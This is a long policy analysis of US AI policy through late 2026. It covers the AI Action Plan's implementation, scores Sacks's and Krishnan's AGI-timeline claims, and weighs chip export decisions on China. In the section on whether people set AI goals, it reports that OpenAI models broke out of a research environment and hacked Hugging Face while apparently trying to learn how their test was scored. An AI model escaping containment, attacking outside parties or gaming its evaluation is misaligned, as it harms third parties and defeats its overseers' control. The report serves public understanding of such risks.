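Counts of the plan's recommendations vary. Ball told Statecraft there were "more than 90", and Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, gave a similar figure. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counted 103 in its audit *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The plan has 103 bullet points under its headings, but one, on keeping national security tests up to date, appears twice word for word.

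| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed, with a public result | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |
| Total | 103 |

In June 2026, Ball estimated that agencies had done 30% to 40% of the work, which he thought was good for 11 months. The Wilson Center's figures give 33% if each partly implemented item counts as half done, though Ball was also allowing for classified work that the auditors couldn't see. The Wilson Center found that agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something, such as guidance or a call for proposals. They had done less where success depended on construction, money from Congress or agreements with companies and foreign governments.

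Testing had advanced further than most of the precautions. CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it had also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. These show that CAISI could test powerful models, but the AI Action Plan had argued that new dangers would appear first in American models. CAISI may have tested American models without publishing the results. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies were using the evaluations in their decisions.

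Work on high-security computing was still at an early stage and had not yet produced a finished standard for data centres that could keep out the best foreign spies. NIST had published a first draft on threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations. The agency that looks after American nuclear weapons had opened a cloud service for secret data, and Trump had ordered a plan for more computing of this kind in his June 2026 memorandum on national security.

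The plan's biosecurity measures had fared worst. A 2024 screening policy still applied to federally funded research, but the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement proposed in the plan. It also found no OSTP system through which DNA suppliers could warn each other about suspicious customers. This is striking because officials had written that AI could create new ways to make pathogens, and a data-sharing system can be built without new power stations or factories.

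The Labor Department had announced about $50 million in retraining grants for workers and published guidance on learning to use AI. The Wilson Center's article doesn't mention the department's research hub or its scenarios, or DARPA's programme on interpretability and control. Science funding looked stronger. In 2025 Ball had described a $100 million federal initiative for automated laboratories, and a year later the National Science Foundation had announced a $400 million network, with at least $20 million of that coming from philanthropists.

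Ball thought that civil servants and junior political appointees were carrying out the plan rather well, but that the most senior officials reacted to events and had little time for strategy documents. When more capable models alarmed them in 2026, he said, they didn't ask what the plan recommended. By June they were arriving independently at some of its ideas, including outside testing of models and more technical expertise at CAISI.

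## What did Trump's AI officials say about AGI timelines, and how has it held up?

Officials left AGI out of the Action Plan, but within weeks of its publication two of them publicly dismissed the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, called AGI "overhyped" on 9 August 2025. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser for AI, wrote soon afterwards that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Most of Sacks's observations about competition between AI companies were still true in late 2026, but they were never good evidence about when AGI would arrive.

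### What Sacks thought before the post

Sacks worried about AGI before he joined the government. In December 2024, just after Trump chose him as an adviser, *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) described old tweets that Sacks had reportedly deleted. In them, he favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's declared mission to create AGI. He thought the mission was useful if it motivated staff to make good products, but "a reason for concern" if OpenAI might actually succeed.

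The tweets that Goldman quotes don't include a date for AGI. Sacks also had a business reason to criticise OpenAI, because his investment firm, Craft Ventures, owned part of Elon Musk's competing company, xAI. The firm moved to sell its stakes in xAI and Meta when he began advising the White House, according to *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

Worrying about AGI didn't make Sacks want more regulation. When Biden issued his executive order in 2023, Sacks complained that it had ended America's "completely free and unregulated market for software development". So his later opposition to regulation isn't good evidence that he had come to think AGI was far off.

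In mid-2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Sacks and his co-hosts discussed AI risk on their podcast, All-In. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* (2025), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, covers the discussion in detail. Mowshowitz credited the hosts with agreeing several times that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But they also claimed that the fears raised at the first AI safety summit had been discredited, apparently because the dangers hadn't arrived yet. His transcript mostly didn't identify the speakers, so these remarks may not be Sacks's, though Mowshowitz noticed no real disagreement among the hosts. He concluded that they didn't expect superintelligence or even AGI, or at least often talked as if they didn't.

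### The post of 9 August 2025

Sacks made his clearest public statement about AGI from his time in government in an X post two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post in full.

He started with the "doomers", his word for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. He said they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He then listed three developments that he thought showed the opposite:

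- The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare them.
- Companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, which he said "shouldn't be possible" after a rapid take-off.
- Models were becoming more specialised in areas such as coding, mathematics and personality, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks called this situation "Goldilocks". Five American companies were competing to build the best models, and he thought their rivalry was helping the country win the AI race and keeping any one of them from gaining too much power. He thought the most likely dystopia was a dominant company allying with the state to censor and control people, not a machine escaping human control.

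He also predicted that open models would probably play a major role, because they offered 80% to 90% of the capability of the best models for 10% to 20% of the cost. He expected many specialised applications to share the profits from AI. He thought people would keep their jobs because AI models needed detailed prompts and repeated checking, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He therefore called predictions of catastrophic job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

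Sacks also qualified his view. He acknowledged strong improvement in the models, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes him cautioning that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change". He also thought a few companies might dominate the market once the investment boom ended. But he didn't give a date for AGI or say what would change his mind.

Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, endorsed the post. The blog's author was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but took it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. Lichtenberg was less convinced about jobs, citing a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025 and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates".

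### How the claims scored

| Claim in August 2025 | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No rapid take-off has happened | Still true, though AI systems do much more AI research |
| Leading models have similar abilities | Mostly true, with larger gaps on some hard tasks |
| Companies keep overtaking one another | True |
| Models are becoming more specialised | Partly true |
| People must set AI's goals and check its work | True of overall goals, less reassuring about how AI pursues them |

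Sacks was most clearly right that companies kept overtaking one another. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which makes it a fairer guide than any single test. The lead on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. A company that had taken off in the way Sacks described would have stayed in front.

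These changes also suggest that the leading models remained fairly close overall, but the gap between them depends on task difficulty. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes a test in which models played 70 text-based games without being told the rules or the aim. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all the easiest games, while many of its competitors solved 70% to 80%. It solved only 20% of the hardest games, but the others solved less than 5%.

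A customer might see little difference between the models on the easy games, but on the hardest, the best model did at least four times as well as its competitors. That isn't strong evidence of a lasting lead, because the 70 games are split into seven tiers of about ten, so 20% is only around two games. Another company might also overtake Opus 5 with its next release.

Sacks's claim about specialisation is harder to judge because he didn't say how to measure it. Even Mowshowitz, who disagreed with most of what Sacks said about AI, thought in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had particular strengths and that it made sense to use models from all three. But a model can be especially good at coding while also improving at nearly everything else. GPT-5, for example, more than doubled GPT-4's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, despite scoring zero on long-term memory storage. Models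 were becoming more general while keeping some odd weaknesses, which doesn't fit well with Sacks's contrast between specialised models and one that knows everything.

His prediction about jobs is weak evidence of whether AGI is near. In December 2025 he cited a Yale Budget Lab study that found no discernible disruption to the labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. But companies take time to reorganise around new software, so employment could hold up for a while even if AGI were close. Layoffs can also rise because of a weak economy, and executives may blame AI for layoffs caused by their own mistakes.

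### Had a take-off begun?

*AI 2027*, the best-known take-off scenario, sets the take-off in 2027 and keeps China close behind. The lack of a take-off by August 2025 therefore couldn't have refuted it, and Sacks was treating the scenario as a failure two years before its main events were due. Some other people had expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest, and years of close competition are modest evidence against that view.

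By late 2026, better evidence was available about whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Its estimate was 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is more than a fourfold increase in about seven months, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests include too few long tasks.

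However, companies were also buying more chips, hiring more researchers and finding better training methods, which could explain fast growth without AI improving AI. If AI systems were causing a take-off, we would expect progress to keep speeding up as they did more of the research. The progress METR measured did speed up around 2024, but AI was doing very little research on its own then, so something else was probably responsible. Growth in Epoch's index was also fairly steady. Its rise from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was only slightly faster than its average since late 2024.

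The companies' own figures show that the conditions for a take-off had changed a good deal. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic was reporting on itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure deserves more caution than METR's. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a company whose products could do research.

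That month OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is a company's judgement of its own product. Help Net Security, a computer security news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

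AI could do a quarter of a company's research without causing a take-off. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the company would finish its research in 74% of the time, so it would work only about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude did 90% instantly, the company would work ten times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller in both cases, because researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments. This suggests that most of the acceleration would come late, so the lack of a take-off in 2026 isn't strong evidence that one won't happen by 2028.

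Companies could also speed up together. Sacks argued that they couldn't overtake one another if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. That is reasonable if only one company has AI good enough to do AI research. But if three companies have such systems within a few months of each other, they might keep swapping the lead while all of them improve very quickly. At first, the changes of lead on Epoch's index would look much the same as they would without a take-off.

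### Do people still set the goals?

Sacks repeated his point about objectives in a radio interview on 16 December 2025, transcribed in Hewitt (2025), *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*. Asked whether AI might destroy civilisation, he said the idea was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". He compared chatbots to "a better web search" and said they had no mind of their own and did only what people told them.

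In one sense this was still true in late 2026. However well models ran experiments, they still needed people to do the research director's job of choosing projects and checking results. OpenAI said that people set its research priorities, and Anthropic's staff supervised the work that Claude led.

But a system can be dangerous without choosing its own final goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the models seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. They were still "at zero" in Sacks's sense because OpenAI had given them their task, but they pursued it by attacking another company, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to do.

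This is the main weakness in his argument from human direction. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI are often worried about this kind of behaviour, where a system pursues an assigned goal by means that nobody wanted. People still have to write prompts and check results, which limits how much work AI can do without them. That is better evidence about jobs than about safety, and it becomes weaker evidence about jobs as models need less checking.

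### Was imminent AGI "proven wrong"?

Krishnan made a stronger claim than Sacks. After GPT-5 came out, he wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was now "effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain his reasons separately.

He had some grounds for scepticism. GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a larger improvement, and AI executives had made predictions that failed. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. When the six months were nearly over, Mowshowitz estimated the figure at about 40%. Even so, at the end of August Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, still thought developers could build very powerful AI by the end of 2026.

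Mowshowitz objected that GPT-5 showed very little about the next few years. He compared Krishnan's reasoning to dismissing a 1906 warning about the growing risk of a war between great powers because the war hadn't started by 1911. He also thought GPT-5 was roughly on trend. It was a large improvement on the original GPT-4, but OpenAI and its competitors had released so many models in between that the last step looked small. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to use computing power efficiently, so it wasn't a test of how good a much larger model would be.

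The arithmetic supports Mowshowitz. Someone who gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by August 2025 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028 should have lowered the second figure only to about 47% when August passed without it. To justify a much larger change, GPT-5 would have had to fall well below the trend, and METR's results don't suggest that it did.

Whether Krishnan was right depends largely on what he meant by "imminent". Mowshowitz accepted that Krishnan's view was reasonable if he meant within six months or perhaps a year, and on that reading Krishnan seems to have been right. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still thought it was "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all office work (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). If Krishnan meant within the next three or four years, the question was still open at the end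 of 2026.

Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that officials could reject the idea that AGI would arrive within a year and then make policy as though it were decades away. Marcus, who also criticised GPT-5, held a view between those two. He thought AGI was very unlikely by 2029 but expected it roughly between 2033 and 2040. A government that shared his forecast wouldn't need an emergency plan for 2027, but it would have good reason to start slower preparations, such as changes to education and welfare.

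### No take-off yet, or no AGI soon?

Sacks and Krishnan both tended to treat the absence of a take-off as a reason to doubt that AGI was near. But AGI could arrive without a take-off if people steadily improved models through ordinary research until the models could do nearly all office work. A take-off could come afterwards, or might never come because experiments and chip factories slowed progress too much.

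Patel accepts many of the sceptics' observations. He had argued for about a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less productive at real jobs. He still expected superintelligence by 2030, because he thought AI systems would help to build better ones. So someone could agree with Sacks that current models need a great deal of help and still disagree with him completely about the next four years.

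Patel may be wrong about 2030, and so may people inside the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research. This was a prediction, and he published no measurements that outsiders could use to check it. His warning is still somewhat surprising, since his company was spending heavily on AI and the warning prompted politicians to demand a pause.

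Epoch's and METR's results show rapid progress on tasks that testers can set and score. They don't settle the disagreement, because much office work depends on learning from experience over months, which these tests barely cover. But they do make Krishnan's word "proven" hard to defend. A sceptic in late 2026 could still argue that AGI was more than a decade away, but would need to explain why progress on measurable tasks would stop short of it.

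### Where officials disagreed

Dean Ball was much more confident about fast progress than Krishnan, who also helped shape the Action Plan. In August 2025, Ball forecast his mental Boeing 737, while Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

They may have disagreed less than it seems, since Ball also doubted that AGI in his own strict sense was especially close. But Ball expected something that would transform the economy whether or not people called it AGI, and it is unclear from Krishnan's remark whether he did too.

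It is harder to tell when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, expects AGI. He signed the Action Plan, but an official could support it regardless of when he expected AGI, so his signature isn't a forecast we can score.

The denials from Sacks and Krishnan are better evidence than Vance's silence in Paris because they addressed the question directly. Both men played down near-term AGI even though invoking it could have made the race with China seem more urgent, but playing it down also helped them oppose new rules on AI companies. Their statements are fairly good evidence that two of Trump's most influential AI advisers weren't planning on AGI arriving within his term. Ball's forecast shows that they didn't speak for everyone who worked on the policy.

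### Did Sacks or Krishnan change their minds?

In Sacks's December 2025 interview, Hewitt asked whether the country that made the breakthroughs first would gain an exponentially growing advantage. Sacks said "that's possible", which fits badly with his August post. But he quickly moved to a more ordinary reason for staying ahead, that customers and developers tend to stay with the largest technology platform. He also called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "highly overstretched", since anyone could have a powerful AI model on their phone.

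He sounded equally unworried about AI itself at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026. According to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), he feared that Americans might lose to China in a "fit of pessimism" and pass too many state laws. In March he announced that he was no longer the White House AI and crypto adviser, though he continued to influence policy from outside.

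Sacks had earlier compared chatbots to a better web search, but his language had changed by August 2026, when he and Amodei argued online about regulation. Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute" and that his own side thought it was "too powerful to centralize". This suggests that Sacks had come to see the technology as more powerful, or at least found it useful to describe it that way.

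But his conclusion about policy hadn't changed. In August 2025 he feared that one company or the government would control AI, and a year later he cited the same fear to argue against a proposed regulator, which he mocked as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He didn't give a date for AGI in either argument. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". So he had probably revised his view of how powerful current AI was, but there is no clear sign that he expected AGI any sooner than before.

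Krishnan's work in 2026 is also ambiguous evidence of his views on AGI timelines. In May he was part of a team that helped persuade Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. The access was for tests meant to assess the models' capabilities and improve their security. Those tests would be useful whether or not AGI is near, though they might also reflect growing concern about what the next models could do.

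The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reports that other senior officials, including chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had become alarmed by Mythos and other advanced models. They worried that adversaries could use such models to attack banks and government agencies, which isn't a forecast of AGI either. Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June. He planned to keep advising the White House and to start an outside institution that would influence technology policy. When he announced his departure, he said he would work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI", but he didn't specify which ones.

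## What was the race for, and did chip export decisions fit a belief in near AGI?

Trump's officials often talked about winning an AI race but seldom explained what the winner would get. Selling advanced chips to China is reckless if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, but if the winner is the country whose chips and models most of the world uses, refusing to sell them means losing customers. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the administration restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, approved sales of a much faster chip, and then limited Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries. These decisions fit a race for customers better than a race to AGI, though trade talks and lobbying also explain a good deal.

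### Two meanings of winning

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the case for racing to AGI before criticising it. The case depends on a take-off, because without one the country in second place would catch up within a year or so.

Rivals must also be unable to catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite some writers who think spies would steal the technology too quickly for any lead to last. The leader would also have to turn better AI into power over other countries, perhaps by using it to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this.

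Finally, the winning country must be able to control the system it builds. If it can't, the system might end up in charge, and the country would have gained nothing by being first.

Suppose someone thinks AGI is coming and gives each of these four conditions a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. By that estimate, the chance of a lasting national advantage is only about 13%. So a person can expect AGI by 2028 and still doubt that it matters much who gets there first.

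The race for customers doesn't depend on AGI. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips, so switching to another company's chips is expensive, and Nvidia can use the income from sales to design better ones. Countries that rely on American technology may also be more open to American pressure. This race has no finish, since a country could lead for a decade and then lose its customers to a cheaper supplier.

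Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the market-share argument for selling to China. He says a ban would push Chinese buyers towards domestic companies such as Huawei, which could use the business to improve their chips and compete with Nvidia abroad. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) points out that he has a financial incentive, since he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial services company, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, saying Nvidia wants China "hooked" and then dependent.

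Several officials supported some version of this argument. The Action Plan called for the "largest AI ecosystem", and Sacks said in December 2025 that customers and developers tend to stay with the biggest platform. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

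The case for a race to AGI came mostly from outside the administration. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made that case to Congress in 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in a widely read essay that year. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could refer to either race. Vance feared that America would end up under Chinese-controlled AI if it paused, but he didn't say that AGI was close. No senior official seems to have argued in public that AGI would arrive within Trump's term and give the first country to build it lasting dominance.

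Officials could also support chip controls for military reasons. Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that the US and China both see advanced chips as "foundational to the future of military superiority". An army can use AI to find targets or plan supplies without anything close to AGI.

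### The Diffusion rule and the H20

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it wouldn't enforce Biden's AI Diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said the worldwide licensing rule would stifle American innovation and treat dozens of friendly countries as second-class, and they promised a replacement.

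Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that industry and allied governments had protested the rule. BIS didn't formally rescind it for another 18 months, and in the meantime companies were unsure which provisions still applied. Dropping the rule fits a race for customers, but it doesn't conflict much with a race to AGI, since most of the countries that gained were not rivals.

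The H20 is a better test because Nvidia designed it for China, making it slow enough to sell there under Biden's controls. On 9 April 2025, officials told the company that it would need a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. Of all the administration's chip decisions in 2025, this one best fits a belief that AGI was near, although worry about the Chinese military would explain it equally well.

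The restriction on H20 sales to China lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Lutnick told CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. He also said the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China dominates. In August, Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and called the chip obsolete. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

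### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025, Trump went much further and agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing speed. He decided this after a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

The government would take 25% through an import tariff. Nvidia had to bring the chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them on to China. This was probably a way around the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, BIS began to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse. One condition was that American buyers still had an adequate supply.

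By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. A company that could run 600,000 H200s together at 40% of their maximum speed would perform 10^26 operations in about five days. That is the threshold at which Biden required American developers to report a model. No Chinese company was due to receive that many chips, but the approved quantities were not trivial.

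Very few of the chips reached China, mostly because Beijing didn't want them to. None had shipped by the time BIS had approved those sales, and in August Nvidia told American regulators that the Chinese government had restricted purchases. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. If it paid the tariff on the full amount, the US government collected about $600 million. Republic World, citing Reuters, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

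The small volumes limited the harm the decision could do, but they are poor evidence of what American officials believed, because BIS had approved the sales before anyone knew how many chips Beijing would let in.

### The position after the November 2026 summit

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. US officials accuse the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Four days after the resignation, BIS released a rule on remote access to American chips, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

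Under the rule, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Officials will consider applications case by case, so renting to Chinese companies isn't banned, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

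The limit is strict for anyone trying to build a frontier model. 750 H200s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But it is hard to see why a government worried about Chinese AGI would restrict the rental of 751 chips after approving the sale of nearly 880,000. A partial explanation is that Chinese companies could rent newer chips abroad than they could legally buy.

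The same rule removed Biden's export control on the weights of the most advanced models. If AGI were close, its weights would be among the most valuable things an American company could send abroad, legally or otherwise. Officials may simply have been removing a regulation that nobody had enforced, and developers had their own reasons to keep their best weights secret. Still, officials chose to drop this control while keeping some other parts of the Diffusion rule.

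BIS (2026) said the rule it was announcing would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. It also said that the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology", so officials were still talking in terms of market share while tightening controls. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule for BIS. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of moving too slowly against Chinese front companies, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

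Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites reports that Trump had postponed tougher limits before the trip. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." China didn't mention chips in its account of the meeting.

The day after the summit, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip allowed in China and that he didn't expect the policy to change. However, Nvidia had announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping the chips, without explaining why. Huang returned as chief executive at Trump's urging, 11 days after resigning.

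Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but said China would then make its own chips. He also told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would be between late 2028 and late 2029. Someone who thought AGI could arrive by the end of Trump's term would be unlikely to choose those years to send China better hardware.

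### When does a sale pay?

Suppose an official is deciding whether to approve a chip sale. Let g be the sale's value to the United States in profits, tax and influence. Let L be the loss to the United States if AGI arrives while the chips are still in use, because they helped China to build it sooner or to compete once it existed. If p is the probability that AGI arrives in that time, the expected loss is p times L, so approving the sale makes sense only if the official believes p is below g/L.

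Suppose g is $5 billion and L is $100 billion. The sale then pays only if AGI has less than a 5% chance of arriving while the chips are in use. These figures are invented, but they show that an official could refuse the sale without believing AGI is near. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. Even at 10%, the expected cost would be $10 billion, twice the gain.

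The result changes if withholding chips speeds up China's own chip industry. Suppose new Chinese factories would replace 40% of the missing computing power before AGI arrived. The sale would then add only $60 billion to the eventual cost, because China would have had some of that computing power anyway. Suppose also that the sale would stop a stronger Huawei from taking $10 billion of business from American companies. The benefit of selling then rises to $15 billion, and the sale is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is below 25%.

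| Assumption | Benefit of selling | Added cost if AGI arrives | Sale pays if the chance of AGI is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips has no effect on Chinese industry | $5 billion | $100 billion | 5% |
| Withholding chips speeds up Chinese industry | $15 billion | $60 billion | 25% |
| It does, but AGI arrives before the new factories open | $15 billion | $100 billion | 15% |
| Reaching AGI first brings little lasting advantage | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |

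The market-share argument for selling chips to China is stronger if AGI is further away. Chip factories take years to build, and export controls on specialised equipment have made advanced American chips hard for China to copy. If AGI were two years off, China couldn't replace many of the chips the US withheld in time. People who see a choice between American chips and equally good Chinese ones are usually thinking about the 2030s.

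Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects the argument even for the longer term. In January 2026 he wrote that America "cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", because China is determined to develop its own industry whatever America does. He argued that this will take many years and that selling chips only helps China in the meantime. If he is right, selling doesn't prevent Huawei's rise, and the threshold goes back to 5%.

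Beijing's behaviour supports him. It held back hundreds of thousands of H200s even though Chinese companies needed more computing power, which suggests that it was willing to accept slower progress to help its own chipmakers. Huang could reply that unrestricted sales in earlier years would have left China less determined to make its own chips. That may be true, but it doesn't justify a decision made in December 2025.

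Smuggling complicates the arguments on both sides. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, some of them at military research organisations. According to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026), Huang testified in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers. Refusing a sale achieves less than the calculation assumes if the buyer simply turns to a smuggler. But smugglers would struggle to supply 880,000 chips, so legal sales still matter.

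### Four explanations

*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. The criticism is fair if winning means getting to AGI first or keeping China militarily weaker. But an official who measured success by sales could answer that supplying China was part of winning.

Disbelief in near-term AGI explains why so few officials seem to have worried about what China would do with the H200s. Sacks had called AGI "overhyped" four months before Trump approved the sales. But disbelief can't explain why officials stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 or kept Blackwell chips out of the country. They would have had no reason to do either if they had thought of AI as ordinary business software, so they must have had some other worry, most likely about China's armed forces.

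The reasons officials gave come closest to a different theory, that advantage comes from market share. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and the administration dropped the Diffusion rule partly to please foreign customers. But several decisions were bad for market share. The 25% charge made American chips more expensive for the customers Lutnick wanted to win, and refusing to sell Blackwell gave Huawei a better chance to compete. The November rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips, although renting also keeps developers on Nvidia's software.

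Trade bargaining explains the timing better. In September 2025, the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded a month later with broad controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved their measures under a truce. Trump approved the H200 soon afterwards. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, he again avoided new limits in November 2026, shortly before seeing Xi and weeks before China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire.

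Trading chips for rare earths was a poor bargain, though. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Chinese shipments of rare earths were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Beijing also refused to let most of the H200s in, so it can't have valued them very highly as a concession. A president who expected AGI soon might still trade chips for minerals if American factories were about to run out, but he would presumably want more in return.

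There is also a lot of evidence of lobbying. In December 2025, Huang met Trump, and a proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips disappeared from the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom some months before Trump approved the H200. The timing doesn't prove the gift influenced him. Huang later told senators he didn't believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him get his job back.

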